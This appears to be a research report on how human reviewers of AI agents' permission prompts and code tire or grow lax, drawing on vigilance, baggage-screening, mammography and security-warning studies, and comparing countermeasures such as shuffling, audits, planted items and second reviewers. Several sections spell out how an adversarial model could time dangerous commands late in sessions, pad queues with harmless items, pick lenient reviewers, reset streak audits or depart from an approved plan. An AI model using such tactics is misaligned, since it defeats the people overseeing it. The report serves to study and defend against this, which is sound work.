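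Anthropic published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and the company benefits when its agent runs for longer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The company had an incentive to compare its classifier with inattentive people, and outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was because the announcement does not list the commands. That incentive is a reason to doubt the exact figures, but favourable design is a poor explanation for a split as large as 800 to 6.

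Despite the headline comparison, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully in its first report. In its August announcement, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The 13.6% figure is an average across paid testers, so it does not show how a careful engineer would do.

The software developer Simon Willison discussed the results on his blog. He accepted the case against constant prompts but pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through. He wanted more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, an approach that doesn't rely on a person or a classifier noticing the danger.

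### Shorter tests with more bad requests

People blocked far more in two smaller experiments from outside the company. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people who did not work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven 60% of the time and the rest 6% of the time.

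In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. For example, an agent might ask to send a report to an approved auditor after filling the report with data the user had said not to share. One group saw a conventional prompt with a short description. Other groups saw progressively more information, up to a display that showed the user's original instructions beside a summary of what the action would do, with links to the evidence.

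| Experiment | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 14% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | 50% | 76% | 14% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% | 6% |

The prevalence effect would produce this pattern, since people who meet a bad request every two or three prompts have good reason to keep looking, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that it did. For instance, Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions instead of shell commands, and some of the seven actions were mild, such as telephoning the airport to confirm a flight, which only 12% of participants refused to allow.

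The results from Hossain and colleagues also show that people can approve most unsafe requests even when they aren't tired. With the conventional prompt, participants approved 55% of unsafe requests in a run of only 12 prompts, because the prompt left out information they needed. With the fullest display, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8 and the criterion fell from about 0.8 to 0.2, so the extra information made people both better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones and readier to refuse. The median decision time also rose from 16 seconds to 33, a large increase for someone who answers a hundred prompts a day.

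### Habituation to security warnings

Researchers studied the same problem in computer security warnings long before coding agents existed. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes two experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that closely resemble the one with the swapped prompt. In the first, online workers clicked through a rapid series of dialog boxes before the message changed, and only 14% recognised the change immediately. In the second, showing the box more often cut the share who recognised the change to about a third. The experimenters controlled how often each person saw the box, so this result supports the view that repetition itself reduces attention, which the fall from 17% to 5% cannot establish alone. But failing to notice new text in a box is a less serious mistake than approving a dangerous command.

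People's response to a repeated warning weakens quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept dropping after that. Vance and colleagues then scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. On average, people's gaze rested on 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth, with some recovery overnight.

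People who pay less attention to a warning may still respond correctly, because they may recognise it at a glance. In a three-week field experiment with 102 students, Vance and colleagues tested whether less attention led to worse decisions. The students used an app store that the researchers had built to look independent. Each weekday, they had to choose, install and rank three of ten apps. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students not to install any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos, and had tested them to make sure they knew the list. Students who ignored the rule too often risked losing course credit.

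Fifty-five of the students saw a warning that always looked the same, though the permissions in it changed. They refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% after three weeks. The other 47 saw a warning that switched at random between 16 designs, half of them animated. They also refused 87% at the start, but still refused 76% after three weeks. In the fitted model, each further warning lowered the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the varied one. After a break of a day or more, the odds of refusing were about 2.2 times as high, but the estimate is imprecise, and its range of uncertainty just includes no recovery.

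Habituation may not be the only explanation, since students may also have learned that they could safely ignore the warnings because nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues point out that students who saw varied designs also faced no consequences, yet kept refusing risky apps. But the analysis covers only risky apps, so it does not show whether the varied designs helped students tell risky apps from safe ones or just made them warier of installing any app.

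A coding agent's permission prompts resemble the fixed warning in that they show new text in a familiar frame, but they are harder on the user. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, more than a third of them for risky apps, while a developer may see 50 prompts in one session, none of them for anything dangerous. Varying the design might slow habituation here too, but having to find the command in a new layout each time would also give developers more reason to switch the prompts off.

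### A simulated reviewer who tires

The argument in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that asking a tiring reviewer about fewer actions can be safer rests on a simulation, which Emre Turan published in June 2026. Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of which needed a person's approval or should never run. A guard made up of simple rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It allowed actions below some threshold and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous action at the ℓth review was

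r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here C is the reviewer's capacity. With C at 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further one, and from the 65th onward catches only a fifth of dangerous actions. Turan varied the threshold to find the share of actions that the guard should send on:

| Capacity | Danger let through when asking about everything | Danger let through at the best setting | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best setting |
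|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 reviews | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| 50 reviews | 39% | 22% | 72% |

The arithmetic behind the middle row is simple. Over 125 reviews, this reviewer's average reliability is 48%, and over 80 reviews (64% of the actions) it is 65%. If the guard itself allows a share g of the dangerous actions and the reviewer catches an average share r̄ of those it sends on, the total that gets through is

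g + (1 − g)(1 − r̄)

With g at 10% and r̄ at 65%, the formula gives 42%, the figure Turan reports. When the guard asks about everything, g is zero and the formula gives 52%. The simulation's 57% is a little higher, probably because more of the dangerous actions came late in the list.

Asking the reviewer about fewer requests helps only if the guard leaves out mostly harmless ones. The dangerous requests then come up earlier, while the reviewer is still fresh. Skipping reviews at random would always let more danger through, because in this model every review has some chance of catching something.

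Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When the guard sent 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

These results depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed. Nobody has fitted its perfect start, two-point steps or 20% floor to real reviewers, and Turan calls for a human study to do so. Anthropic's testers had much lower catch rates, 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts. If those two rates replace the assumed curve and the guard still allows 10% of the dangerous actions itself, 90% of the danger gets through when the guard asks about everything and 89% when it asks about 80 actions. Asking less is still slightly better, but fatigue makes little difference when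 reviewers catch so little at the start.

Showing people fewer prompts may also change their behaviour in ways that the model leaves out. In a second group in Yan's experiment, a language model approved eight routine actions, so participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18, including all seven for excessive actions. They blocked 54% of the seven, no better than the 60% among people who saw every prompt. A third group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, mostly choosing "ask", and saw about 11 prompts each. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action individually. Yan did not assign everyone in the third group at random. The experiment also does not test the fatigue curve, because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone.

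## What the cases share, and what a model could gain by choosing the order

The table lists the clearest results from each of the seven cases. "Unknown" means nobody recorded false alarms well enough to tell a loss of sensitivity from a rise in the criterion.

| Task | Share of bad items | Who or what set the order | What changed | Size of the change | Sensitivity or criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
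| Watching Mackworth's clock | About 1 move in 150 | Experimenter | Detection fell after half an hour | About 10% | Disputed, mostly criterion and lapses |
| Screening baggage | Well under 1%, plus planted threats | Passengers' arrival | Hit rate fell during busy sessions | 87% to 81% | Unknown |
| Reading mammograms in England | About 1% | Appointment times | Readers recalled fewer women by the 200th case | 4.66% to 3.24% | Criterion |
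| Judging asylum claims, loans and pitches | A third of loans; judges and umpires rejected about 70% | Court queues, experimenters, pitchers | Approval was less likely after an approval | 0.5 to 8.1 points | Probably criterion |
| Labelling sentences yes or no | Not applicable | Researchers | "Yes" was less likely after a "yes" | 4 to 14 points | Probably criterion |
| Reviewing code | Two files in five, in the experiment | File names; researchers in the experiment | Developers found fewer bugs in the last file; approval of agents' code rose | 57% to 40% (both bugs combined); 30% to 37% | Unknown |
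| Approving a coding agent's commands | One per session | The agent's work | Testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts | 17% to 5% | Unknown |

Where researchers could separate the two measures, most of the change was in the criterion. A shift in criterion does little for an item that looks plainly dangerous, which limits how much position can help a bad item. The largest losses came in the two coding cases, where nobody knows which measure changed.

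### Why some reviewers decline and others do not

Nearly all the research on declining attention comes from laboratories. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in Medline, a database of medical research, but only four from real workplaces. Two of the four studied radar operators, and their results conflict. In one, wartime operators began to miss more targets after 30 minutes when looking for submarines and after 45 minutes when looking for aircraft. The other mixed simulated signals into live air traffic and found no decline among 16 operators.

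Mammogram readers set their own pace, unlike Mackworth's observers, but that alone can't be enough to prevent a decline. Developers in the file-order experiment also set their own pace and still found fewer bugs in the last file.

Workload explains much of the baggage result. Buser and colleagues point out that neither standard theory of the vigilance decrement fits it. Boredom should have caused the steepest decline when few bags came through, but the decline appeared only when screeners were busy, and exhausted screeners should not have become faster. Buser and colleagues favour Rubinstein's 2020 theory that people on a long search save effort by speeding up and reporting fewer targets. English breast readers also sped up and reported fewer targets, but they had more time to spare. They still spent an average of 55 seconds on the 200th woman, while the screeners averaged less than four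 seconds a bag.

Medical specialists can become less accurate over a longer day. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. In the last two hours, 2% of their reports differed from the final interpretation in a way that could affect the patient, compared with 1% earlier. Hanna and colleagues examined 2.9 million examinations and found more such discrepancies on longer shifts and when radiologists had more images to read. The English mammography result covers a few hours of reading, so it does not conflict with these findings.

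Training helps with some of these effects, but apparently not with the effect of rare targets. Experienced asylum judges were less likely to lean toward the opposite of their last decision. But Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how much rare targets shifted the criterion. Feedback can help by showing breast-screening readers the cancers they missed, but it can also do harm by repeatedly confirming that targets are rare.

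The effect of stakes was clearest among the loan officers, who were barely influenced by their previous decision once their pay depended on accuracy. Anthropic's testers, who missed the most, were working on a coding task where a wrong approval had no consequences for them. But no two of the seven cases differ in only one respect, so it's unclear how much each of these conditions contributed.

### What a late position is worth

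For an adversarial model, the value of a position is the increase in the chance that a bad item gets through.

| Reviewers and positions | Chance of passing in the earlier position | Chance of passing in the later position | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding-agent testers, early and after 50 prompts | 83% | 95% | 12 |
| Code reviewers, first and last file | 43% | 60% | 17 |
| Busy baggage screeners, early and late in a session | 13% | 19% | 6 |
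| Norwegian radiologists, 10th and 200th case | 11% | 15% | 4 |
| English breast readers, start and 200th case | About 26% | No reliable change | None measurable |

The first four gains overstate the benefit of choosing the order because they compare a bad position with a good one. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of the dangerous commands got through across all positions, so placing one after 50 prompts adds about 9 percentage points to the rate a model would get without choosing.

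Even that gain may not be real, since hasty testers probably reached 50 prompts more often than careful ones. A model that waited would avoid some careful testers whose sessions ended sooner, but it would also lose its chance in every short session.

Delaying a dangerous command looks more useful to a model that has to avoid detection. The chance that a tester blocks the command falls from 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 prompts, which matters if one block leads to an investigation or if a plan needs several approvals. If the decisions were independent, five dangerous commands would all pass 39% of the time early in a session and 77% of the time after 50 prompts. The real difference is probably smaller, because someone who approves the first command without reading it is likely to approve the others too.

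The 17-point gain in code review comes from a single experiment with two bugs, and records from real projects suggest a much smaller effect. In English breast screening, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no measurable loss in readers' performance over 200 cases, so a model would have no measurable gain from choosing a case's position. The English data don't rule out a loss as large as Norway's, but a model would gain only about 4 points from it, and a second reader would examine the same mammogram.

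The gains from sequence effects are smaller still, such as the 1.6 points estimated for the sentence task.

### Volume and ordinary misses

Adding harmless items can raise the miss rate more than reordering the stream can. In the first baggage experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, making targets rare raised the miss rate by 23 points, more than any gain in the table above. But most real streams are already almost entirely harmless, so reviewers are already more likely to miss a bad item before a model does anything.

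It is unclear how much more a model could gain by making bad items very rare, because the two best sources give different estimates. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion rose roughly in a straight line as targets became rarer, by about 0.05 standard deviations per percentage point. At that rate, going from one bad item in 100 to one in 1,000 would barely matter, because the change is less than one percentage point. In the Airport Scanner data, detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so the same change would reduce detection as much as going from one in 10 to one in 100. Neither estimate is secure, because few of the studies Caruso and colleagues pooled used targets rarer than 1%, and the Airport Scanner players were unfamiliar with the game's rarest items. Even if the logarithmic pattern is right, a model would have to supply 900 more harmless items for each bad one to get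 that reduction.

Extra harmless items could even make a reviewer stricter. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people widened their idea of what belonged in it, an effect called prevalence-induced concept change. A reviewer who reacted this way to many harmless commands would start to block mild ones they used to approve.

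Lyu and colleagues found that feedback reversed the effect, so that people narrowed the category instead of widening it. In searches for road hazards and for cancerous blood cells, people without feedback did not reliably shift either way. Laboratory studies with constant feedback therefore probably exaggerate how much volume would affect someone who approves an agent's commands and seldom gets feedback.

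In the permission-prompt experiment, the effects of order and volume can't be separated, because placing a command after 50 prompts requires showing the tester 50 prompts first. Both effects matter less than the testers' baseline miss rate. Even early in a session, a model that didn't choose its timing would have got a dangerous command past five testers in six.

An agent that could steer its requests to a lenient reviewer could also gain more than one that could only time them. In the New York immigration court, grant rates differed by over 70 percentage points between judges, far more than any effect of the previous decision. Differences between airport screeners also outweighed the effect of time on task.

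### What a model would need

To profit from order, an adversarial model would need four things:

1. **Control of the queue.** The model has to decide when the bad item comes up, or at least what comes before it.
2. **Enough harmless items.** They have to look like normal work, because a pointless run of requests may itself arouse suspicion.
3. **Knowledge of the reviewer's state.** An average effect is a poor guide to one person on one afternoon.
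4. **An effect of known direction.** If the model guesses the direction wrongly, its chosen order makes a block more likely.

A coding agent that asks permission for each command comes closest to having all four. It divides the task into steps and chooses most of their order, the work involves dozens or hundreds of harmless commands, and the software around it can record each answer and how long it took. The likely direction of the effect is also known, since testers blocked less often as sessions went on.

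The user can take this control away, however. If the user switches prompts off, there is no reviewer to tire. In auto mode, an action gained nothing from coming late in a session, because the classifier did not get worse over time. Anthropic says that Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. People then start deciding right after repeated blocks, and the experiment did not test whether they are more careful then.

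An agent that submits pull requests has less control. It influences which files a change contains and how they are arranged, but people decide which tasks to assign and when to review the results. It may see every comment and approval, but it can learn little from them about how a particular reviewer is changing. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers' approval rates rose by about 6 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 25 points between individuals. Much of that spread is chance, because many of them had done few reviews, but a model with the same records would face the same noise. The time from opening a pull request to its review had almost no correlation with whether the reviewer approved (0.08).

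Reviewers' comments are also hard to interpret. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up on reviewer habituation, starts from the hypothesis that comments show declining effort before approval rates rise. It concludes that no single fixed measure of style can track every reviewer, because some focus on naming, some on tests and some on documentation.

A model has even less to gain from sequence effects when someone else sets the order, as in baggage and breast screening. When paid raters compare chatbots' answers, the developer normally decides which answers appear together, so a model that writes one of them doesn't control what the rater saw before.

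Similarity between consecutive items also makes sequence effects harder for a model to exploit, because it can strengthen effects that run in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues found that asylum judges were 6.2 percentage points less likely to grant a claim after granting one from the same nationality, but only 2.0 points less likely when the nationalities differed. If a reviewer behaves like these judges, a harmless item that closely resembles the bad one would be the worst item to place before it. But when radiologists matched shapes, their answers moved toward the previous image, and moved further when the images were similar.

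### Whether models have done this

None of the studies of the seven cases shows an AI model ordering its outputs to get a bad one approved. None tested for this, so they are only weak evidence that models do not do it. Turan's study comes closest, with an attacker that hides a malicious action behind harmless ones, but both the attacker and the tiring reviewer were simulated. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Those attacks tested the classifier rather than a person's attention, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

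In the seven cases, only baseball pitchers choose the next item after seeing the reviewer's last decision. Umpires were slightly less likely to call a strike after calling one, so a pitcher would do best to save doubtful pitches until after a called ball. Chen and colleagues found that pitchers did roughly this, since the next pitch was 1.7 percentage points more likely to be a true strike after a called strike than after a called ball. Ordinary tactics could produce the same pattern, and the data do not show that pitchers had noticed the umpires' bias.

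A model would not need to plan such an order, because training on human approval can reward whatever gets approved.

### Repeated login prompts

Attackers have already used repeated requests to wear down the people who approve them. In a common form of multifactor authentication (MFA), a user logs in by entering a password and then pressing "approve" on a phone notification. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes how attackers who have obtained a password trigger prompts repeatedly, sometimes hundreds in a short time, until the user approves one. CISA calls this MFA fatigue. The user may press the button by accident, to stop the interruptions, or because they assume one of the requests is genuine.

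This attack depends more on repetition than on order. Every prompt is another attempt and a refusal barely sets the attacker back, so the attacker does not need to hide a bad request among harmless ones or know how tired the user is. If a user had a 1% chance of approving any one prompt, 100 independent prompts would give the attacker a 63% chance of success. CISA advises organisations to investigate refused prompts, partly because a refusal may mean that someone has stolen the password.

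CISA's interim remedy is number matching. The login screen shows a number, and the user must type it into the phone app to approve the request. When an attacker starts the login, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the user can't approve it by reflex. Sending more prompts no longer helps the attacker, because each attempt produces a new number. CISA still ranks number matching below phishing-resistant MFA, and an attacker could try to trick the user into entering the number.

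The method would transfer only partly to an agent's permission prompts. Software could make reflexive approval harder by requiring the user to type something from the command, such as the name of the folder the agent wants to delete. But a person who reads a shell command may not know whether it is safe, whereas a person who gets a login prompt usually knows whether they are trying to log in. Typing part of the command would help with the first problem in Anthropic's experiment, which was testers who did not read the command, but it would do little for any testers who read it and did not understand it.

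## Which protocols reduce the risk

Number matching makes it harder for reviewers to approve requests by reflex. Other protocols prevent a model from choosing where an item appears in the review sequence, keep reviewers alert, or catch what reviewers miss. These protocols differ widely in the resources they require and in how thoroughly researchers have tested them.

### Random order

Software outside the agent's control can shuffle a queue before anyone reviews it. An adversarial model then faces the reviewer's average block rate instead of the lowest one. Suppose reviewers block 17% of dangerous items early in a session and 5% late, as Anthropic's testers did, and half the items fall in each part. A model that can choose a late position faces a 5% chance of a block. After shuffling, it faces

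½ × 17% + ½ × 5% = 11%

The chance of getting through drops only from 95% to 89% for a single item, but from 77% to 56% for a plan that needs five approvals, if the decisions are independent.

Shuffling does not reduce reviewers' fatigue. They still miss 95% of the dangerous items they see late, and accidental bad items get through as often as before because they could already appear anywhere in the order. Shuffling does make fatigue easier to measure, because if early and late items are equally hard on average, a falling hit rate can't be due to the kind of sorting that confounded the parole study.

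The software has to shuffle requests across the whole session. If it shuffles them in groups of ten, the reviewer still sees the 60th request submitted somewhere between 51st and 60th.

Some work has to happen in a fixed order. A coding agent can't run a program before installing it, so reviewers mostly have to see its permission prompts as the task produces them. Finished pull requests can wait, so a review tool could shuffle them and the files inside each one. Shuffling the files would prevent a model from placing a bug in the last file reviewed just by choosing the file's name, but reviewers might find related files harder to follow.

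The arithmetic holds for any pattern of fatigue, because an average can't be lower than the minimum. None of the studies in the seven cases tested shuffling against an adversary. The breast-screening trial that reversed one reader's order found no benefit, but nobody in that trial was choosing where cases appeared in the sequence.

### Random audits

In a random audit, someone re-examines a share of the approved items. Let q be that share and d the auditor's hit rate. The audit catches any one bad item with probability qd and misses it with probability 1 − qd. If k bad items got past the reviewers and the audit treats each independently, it misses all of them with probability (1 − qd)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

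1 − (1 − qd)^k

With an auditor who recognises 90% of bad items, this gives:

| Bad items that got past the reviewers | Audit of 10% | Audit of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 27% |
| 5 | 38% | 79% |
| 20 | 85% | Over 99% |

Audits deter repeated misbehavior much better than they prevent a single disaster. An auditor would have to re-examine 56% of all items to have an even chance of catching a single bad one. An audit also happens after approval, so it can stop a faulty code change before release but can't restore a deleted database.

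The result depends heavily on how well the auditor spots bad items. An auditor who caught only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, would have a 24% chance of catching at least one of 20 bad items in a 10% audit. Auditing a small share helps because the auditor can spend far longer on each item. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, recommends also working out why each missed error looked acceptable to the reviewer.

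Audits can also cancel the advantage of a late position without changing the order of items. Suppose reviewers block a share b of bad items at some position, and auditors check a share q of the approvals there and catch a bad item with probability d. A bad item then escapes both review and audit with probability (1 − b)(1 − qd). Auditing 10% of all approvals leaves a bad item with an 86% chance of escaping late in a session and a 76% chance early. Auditing 17% of late approvals and 3% of early ones takes the same work and makes the chance about 81% in either position, so a model gains nothing by waiting.

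A streak audit applies this idea by checking more items after a long run of approvals. But long runs are normal when nearly every item is harmless. A careful reviewer who rightly approves 97% of items will average 32 approvals between refusals, and about one in five stretches of 50 items will contain no refusal. A model that knew the rule could also reset the count by submitting something sure to be refused. Counting all items since the reviewer's last break would avoid both problems. None of the seven cases includes a test of streak audits.

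### Planted test items

Planted items show how often a reviewer catches bad items, which approval rates cannot. Their precision depends on how many there are. If the true hit rate is H, the standard error of an estimate from n planted items is

√(H(1 − H)/n)

A reviewer who blocks 40 out of 50 planted items has an estimated hit rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 89%. With 200 planted items and the same hit rate, the interval is 74% to 85%. If one item in 50 is planted, a reviewer must review 2,500 items to see 50 planted ones, which takes five working weeks at 100 items a day.

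Fifty items are far too few to show whether someone is tiring. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 87% to 81%, like that of the busy baggage screeners, a team would need to plant about 585 items early in sessions and another 585 late. To detect a drop from 17% to 5%, like that of the testers, it would need about 106 early and 106 late.

Severe inattention shows up much sooner. A reviewer who normally blocks 80% of planted items has about a one in 3,000 chance of missing five in a row, while one who blocks 14% has a nearly even chance.

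In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi call planted items "canaries" and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, rotation or retraining. But one miss is weak evidence of fatigue. If a reviewer catches 87% of them when fresh and 81% when tired, a miss multiplies the odds of fatigue by only about 1.5. A rule that waits for several misses would send alert reviewers on breaks less often.

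Planted items take up little of the reviewer's time, but preparing them takes work. They must be harmless if approved, and the set must keep changing so that reviewers don't learn to recognise them. An adversarial model must not be able to recognise them either. In the visual-search experiments, planting one kind of target did not help people find other kinds, so a reviewer who catches most planted items may still miss a new kind of attack.

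Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use the scores to judge performance, and that a measure can stop being reliable once people aim for it. Coney would share anonymized results with the whole team. This protects individuals but may lose some of the benefit, because people who share a task can check more carefully when they expect individual feedback.

### A second reviewer

If one reviewer blocks 13.6% of dangerous commands and a second does equally well, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one blocks a given command is

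1 − (1 − 0.136)² = 25%

Reviewers' errors usually overlap, though, because some items are hard for everyone. If each reviewer has a miss rate m and the correlation between their misses is ρ (0 for independent, 1 for identical), the chance that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the pair blocks 22% of bad items instead of the 25% expected with independent errors. Correlation matters more for good reviewers. Two people who each block 80% of bad items should together miss 4% if their errors are independent, but about 9% if the correlation is 0.3.

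A model can still benefit from waiting if both reviewers tire at the same time. At the testers' rates, a pair of tired reviewers blocks 10% of dangerous commands, while a pair with one tired and one fresh reviewer blocks 21%. Staggering the reviewers' breaks would therefore roughly double the lowest block rate without adding any work.

There is less evidence on second reviewers than their wide use suggests. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found only nine quantitative studies outside health care.

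*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) provides some of the most detailed evidence. In the first experiment, 60 people searched simulated mammograms for a letter E, which appeared in a tenth of the images. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. Their computers were not really connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards. People working alone found 40% of the targets, so two working independently should find 64%, but the pairs found 71%.

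Pairs beat the prediction because people who thought they had a partner each found slightly more targets than people working alone, though this difference could be due to chance. At those higher individual rates, pairs whose errors were independent would have found 73% of the targets, so the actual pairs' errors did overlap a little. Together, the two members of a pair also spent about twice as long on each image as one person working alone, and they raised 3.0 false alarms compared with 1.6, so the experiment does not show that two people do better than one person who takes twice as long.

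In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were perfect for three-quarters of the session and then stopped. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. After the marks stopped, they found 34% of the targets, compared with 36% for people working alone. That difference could easily be due to chance, but with about 19 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate drop in detection.

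Sharing a task can reduce performance more when people work at the same time. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports that people who shared the job of checking an automated system found about 25% fewer failures than people working alone. This difference did not appear when each person expected individual feedback.

Second checks may also be much less independent in practice than on paper. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required second checks on medication, but only about 1% of these were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse already knew what the first had found, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people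 worked in pairs to look for misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together.

A second reviewer should record a decision before seeing the first reviewer's. Pairing reviewers with different expertise also helps, since two people with the same training may misunderstand the same command. Coney recommends occasionally bringing in outside specialists because they have not grown used to the system's output.

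### Breaks, rotation and random assignment

A break can at best restore a reviewer to a fresh reviewer's level, and Anthropic's testers blocked few dangerous commands even early in a session. Breaks help more where fresh reviewers perform well, but the European airport's 20-minute limit brought no measurable gain on average. Because screeners' performance there declined only when they were busy, a limit on the number of items may work better than a time limit.

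Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts for long-running tasks, and rotation between tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI. Switching to another screen does not replace rest. In Helton and Russell's experiment, people who switched to looking for letters were no more accurate afterwards than people who had carried on with the original task. Rotating reviewers makes it harder for a model to learn one reviewer's habits, but a newcomer may lack the context to see what is wrong with a request.

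Assigning items to reviewers at random may matter more than the order in which each reviewer sees them. Suppose one colleague blocks 80% of bad items and another blocks 20%. If a model can choose its reviewer, a bad item has a 20% chance of being blocked, and random assignment raises that to 50%. That gain is five times as large as the gain from shuffling in the earlier example, and real reviewers often differ widely. The drawback is again lost context, since the person who set the task usually knows best what the agent should be doing.

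### Reviewing plans instead of single steps

An agent can present its whole plan for approval instead of asking about each command. The user then makes one decision rather than possibly dozens, and can see how the steps fit together. Seeing the steps together matters for attacks like those Hossain and colleagues studied, where steps that looked harmless on their own added up to something forbidden.

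Users reject Claude's plans far more often than its permission requests. They often do so because they want a different approach, so the higher rejection rate does not show that they would spot a dangerous plan. None of the studies of permission prompts measured how often users catch dangerous plans.

A plan also only describes what the agent is supposed to do, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions. An adversarial model could submit a sound plan and then depart from it. Software therefore has to compare each command with the approved plan and stop the agent when they differ, though this check can also fail.

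Mitchell and colleagues also suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and the user examines all the changes together. This works for edits that someone can undo, but not for a payment or a message already sent.

### Automated filtering

A filter can approve routine requests, which leaves fewer for people to review and can make bad requests less rare among them. If ten of 1,000 requests are bad and the filter sends people 100 requests, including nine of the bad ones, the share of bad requests they see rises from 1% to 9%. The prevalence effect should then weaken, and reviewers have ten times as long for each request.

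Who has the final say matters as much as the filter's accuracy. If a filter blocks a share f of dangerous requests and a person who can overrule it upholds a share h of those blocks, only f × h stay blocked. Anthropic's classifier blocks 89%, so with a user no more careful than its testers, 12% would stay blocked. People may take more care over a request that a filter has already stopped, but nobody has measured whether they do. For the worst cases, such as sending secrets to an outside address, Anthropic uses "hard denies", which the classifier is designed never to approve. To go ahead, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

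A classifier doesn't tire, but it can have blind spots that a model could exploit repeatedly, and random ordering and breaks don't fix those. Retraining or adjusting the classifier can also open new gaps. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier, the new version caught about half of the held-out attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

Miss rates also depend on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version of auto mode, used tasks where the user's aim was clear but the limits on what the agent could touch were unclear. It found a miss rate well above the 17% Anthropic had reported, particularly because the classifier did not check file edits.

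People may also relax when they know a machine has already checked. Talking Logistics' *"Social Loafing" in Human-Robot Teams* (2023) describes an experiment in which people inspected circuit boards for defects. On five occasions, people working alone found an average of 4.2 defects, while people teamed with a robot found 3.3.

Simpler ways of reducing prompts have their own risks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* surveyed commercial products and found that they either let an agent do more without asking or relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage. A sandbox protects the user even when nobody is paying attention, but only if someone has set it up correctly.

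### How the protocols compare

| Protocol | Best use | Main weakness | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | Denying a model its choice of position | Reviewers stay tired | Delay, lost context | Arithmetic; no test against an adversary |
| Random audits | Catching repeated attempts | Likely to miss a single bad item | Auditors' time | Arithmetic; depends on the auditor |
| Planted items | Finding very inattentive reviewers | Can't measure small declines without hundreds of items | Preparing new items | Good in visual search, untested for agents |
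| Separate second reviewer | Catching one person's lapses | Shared blind spots | Twice the review time | Good in the laboratory, mixed at work |
| Breaks and item limits | Busy or long sessions | Can't improve a poor fresh reviewer | More staff or longer queues | Mixed |
| Random assignment | Denying a model its choice of reviewer | Some reviewers remain lenient | Lost context | Large differences between reviewers; no trial |
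| Plan review | Seeing how steps combine | The agent may depart from the plan | Checking that it doesn't | No measured hit rate |
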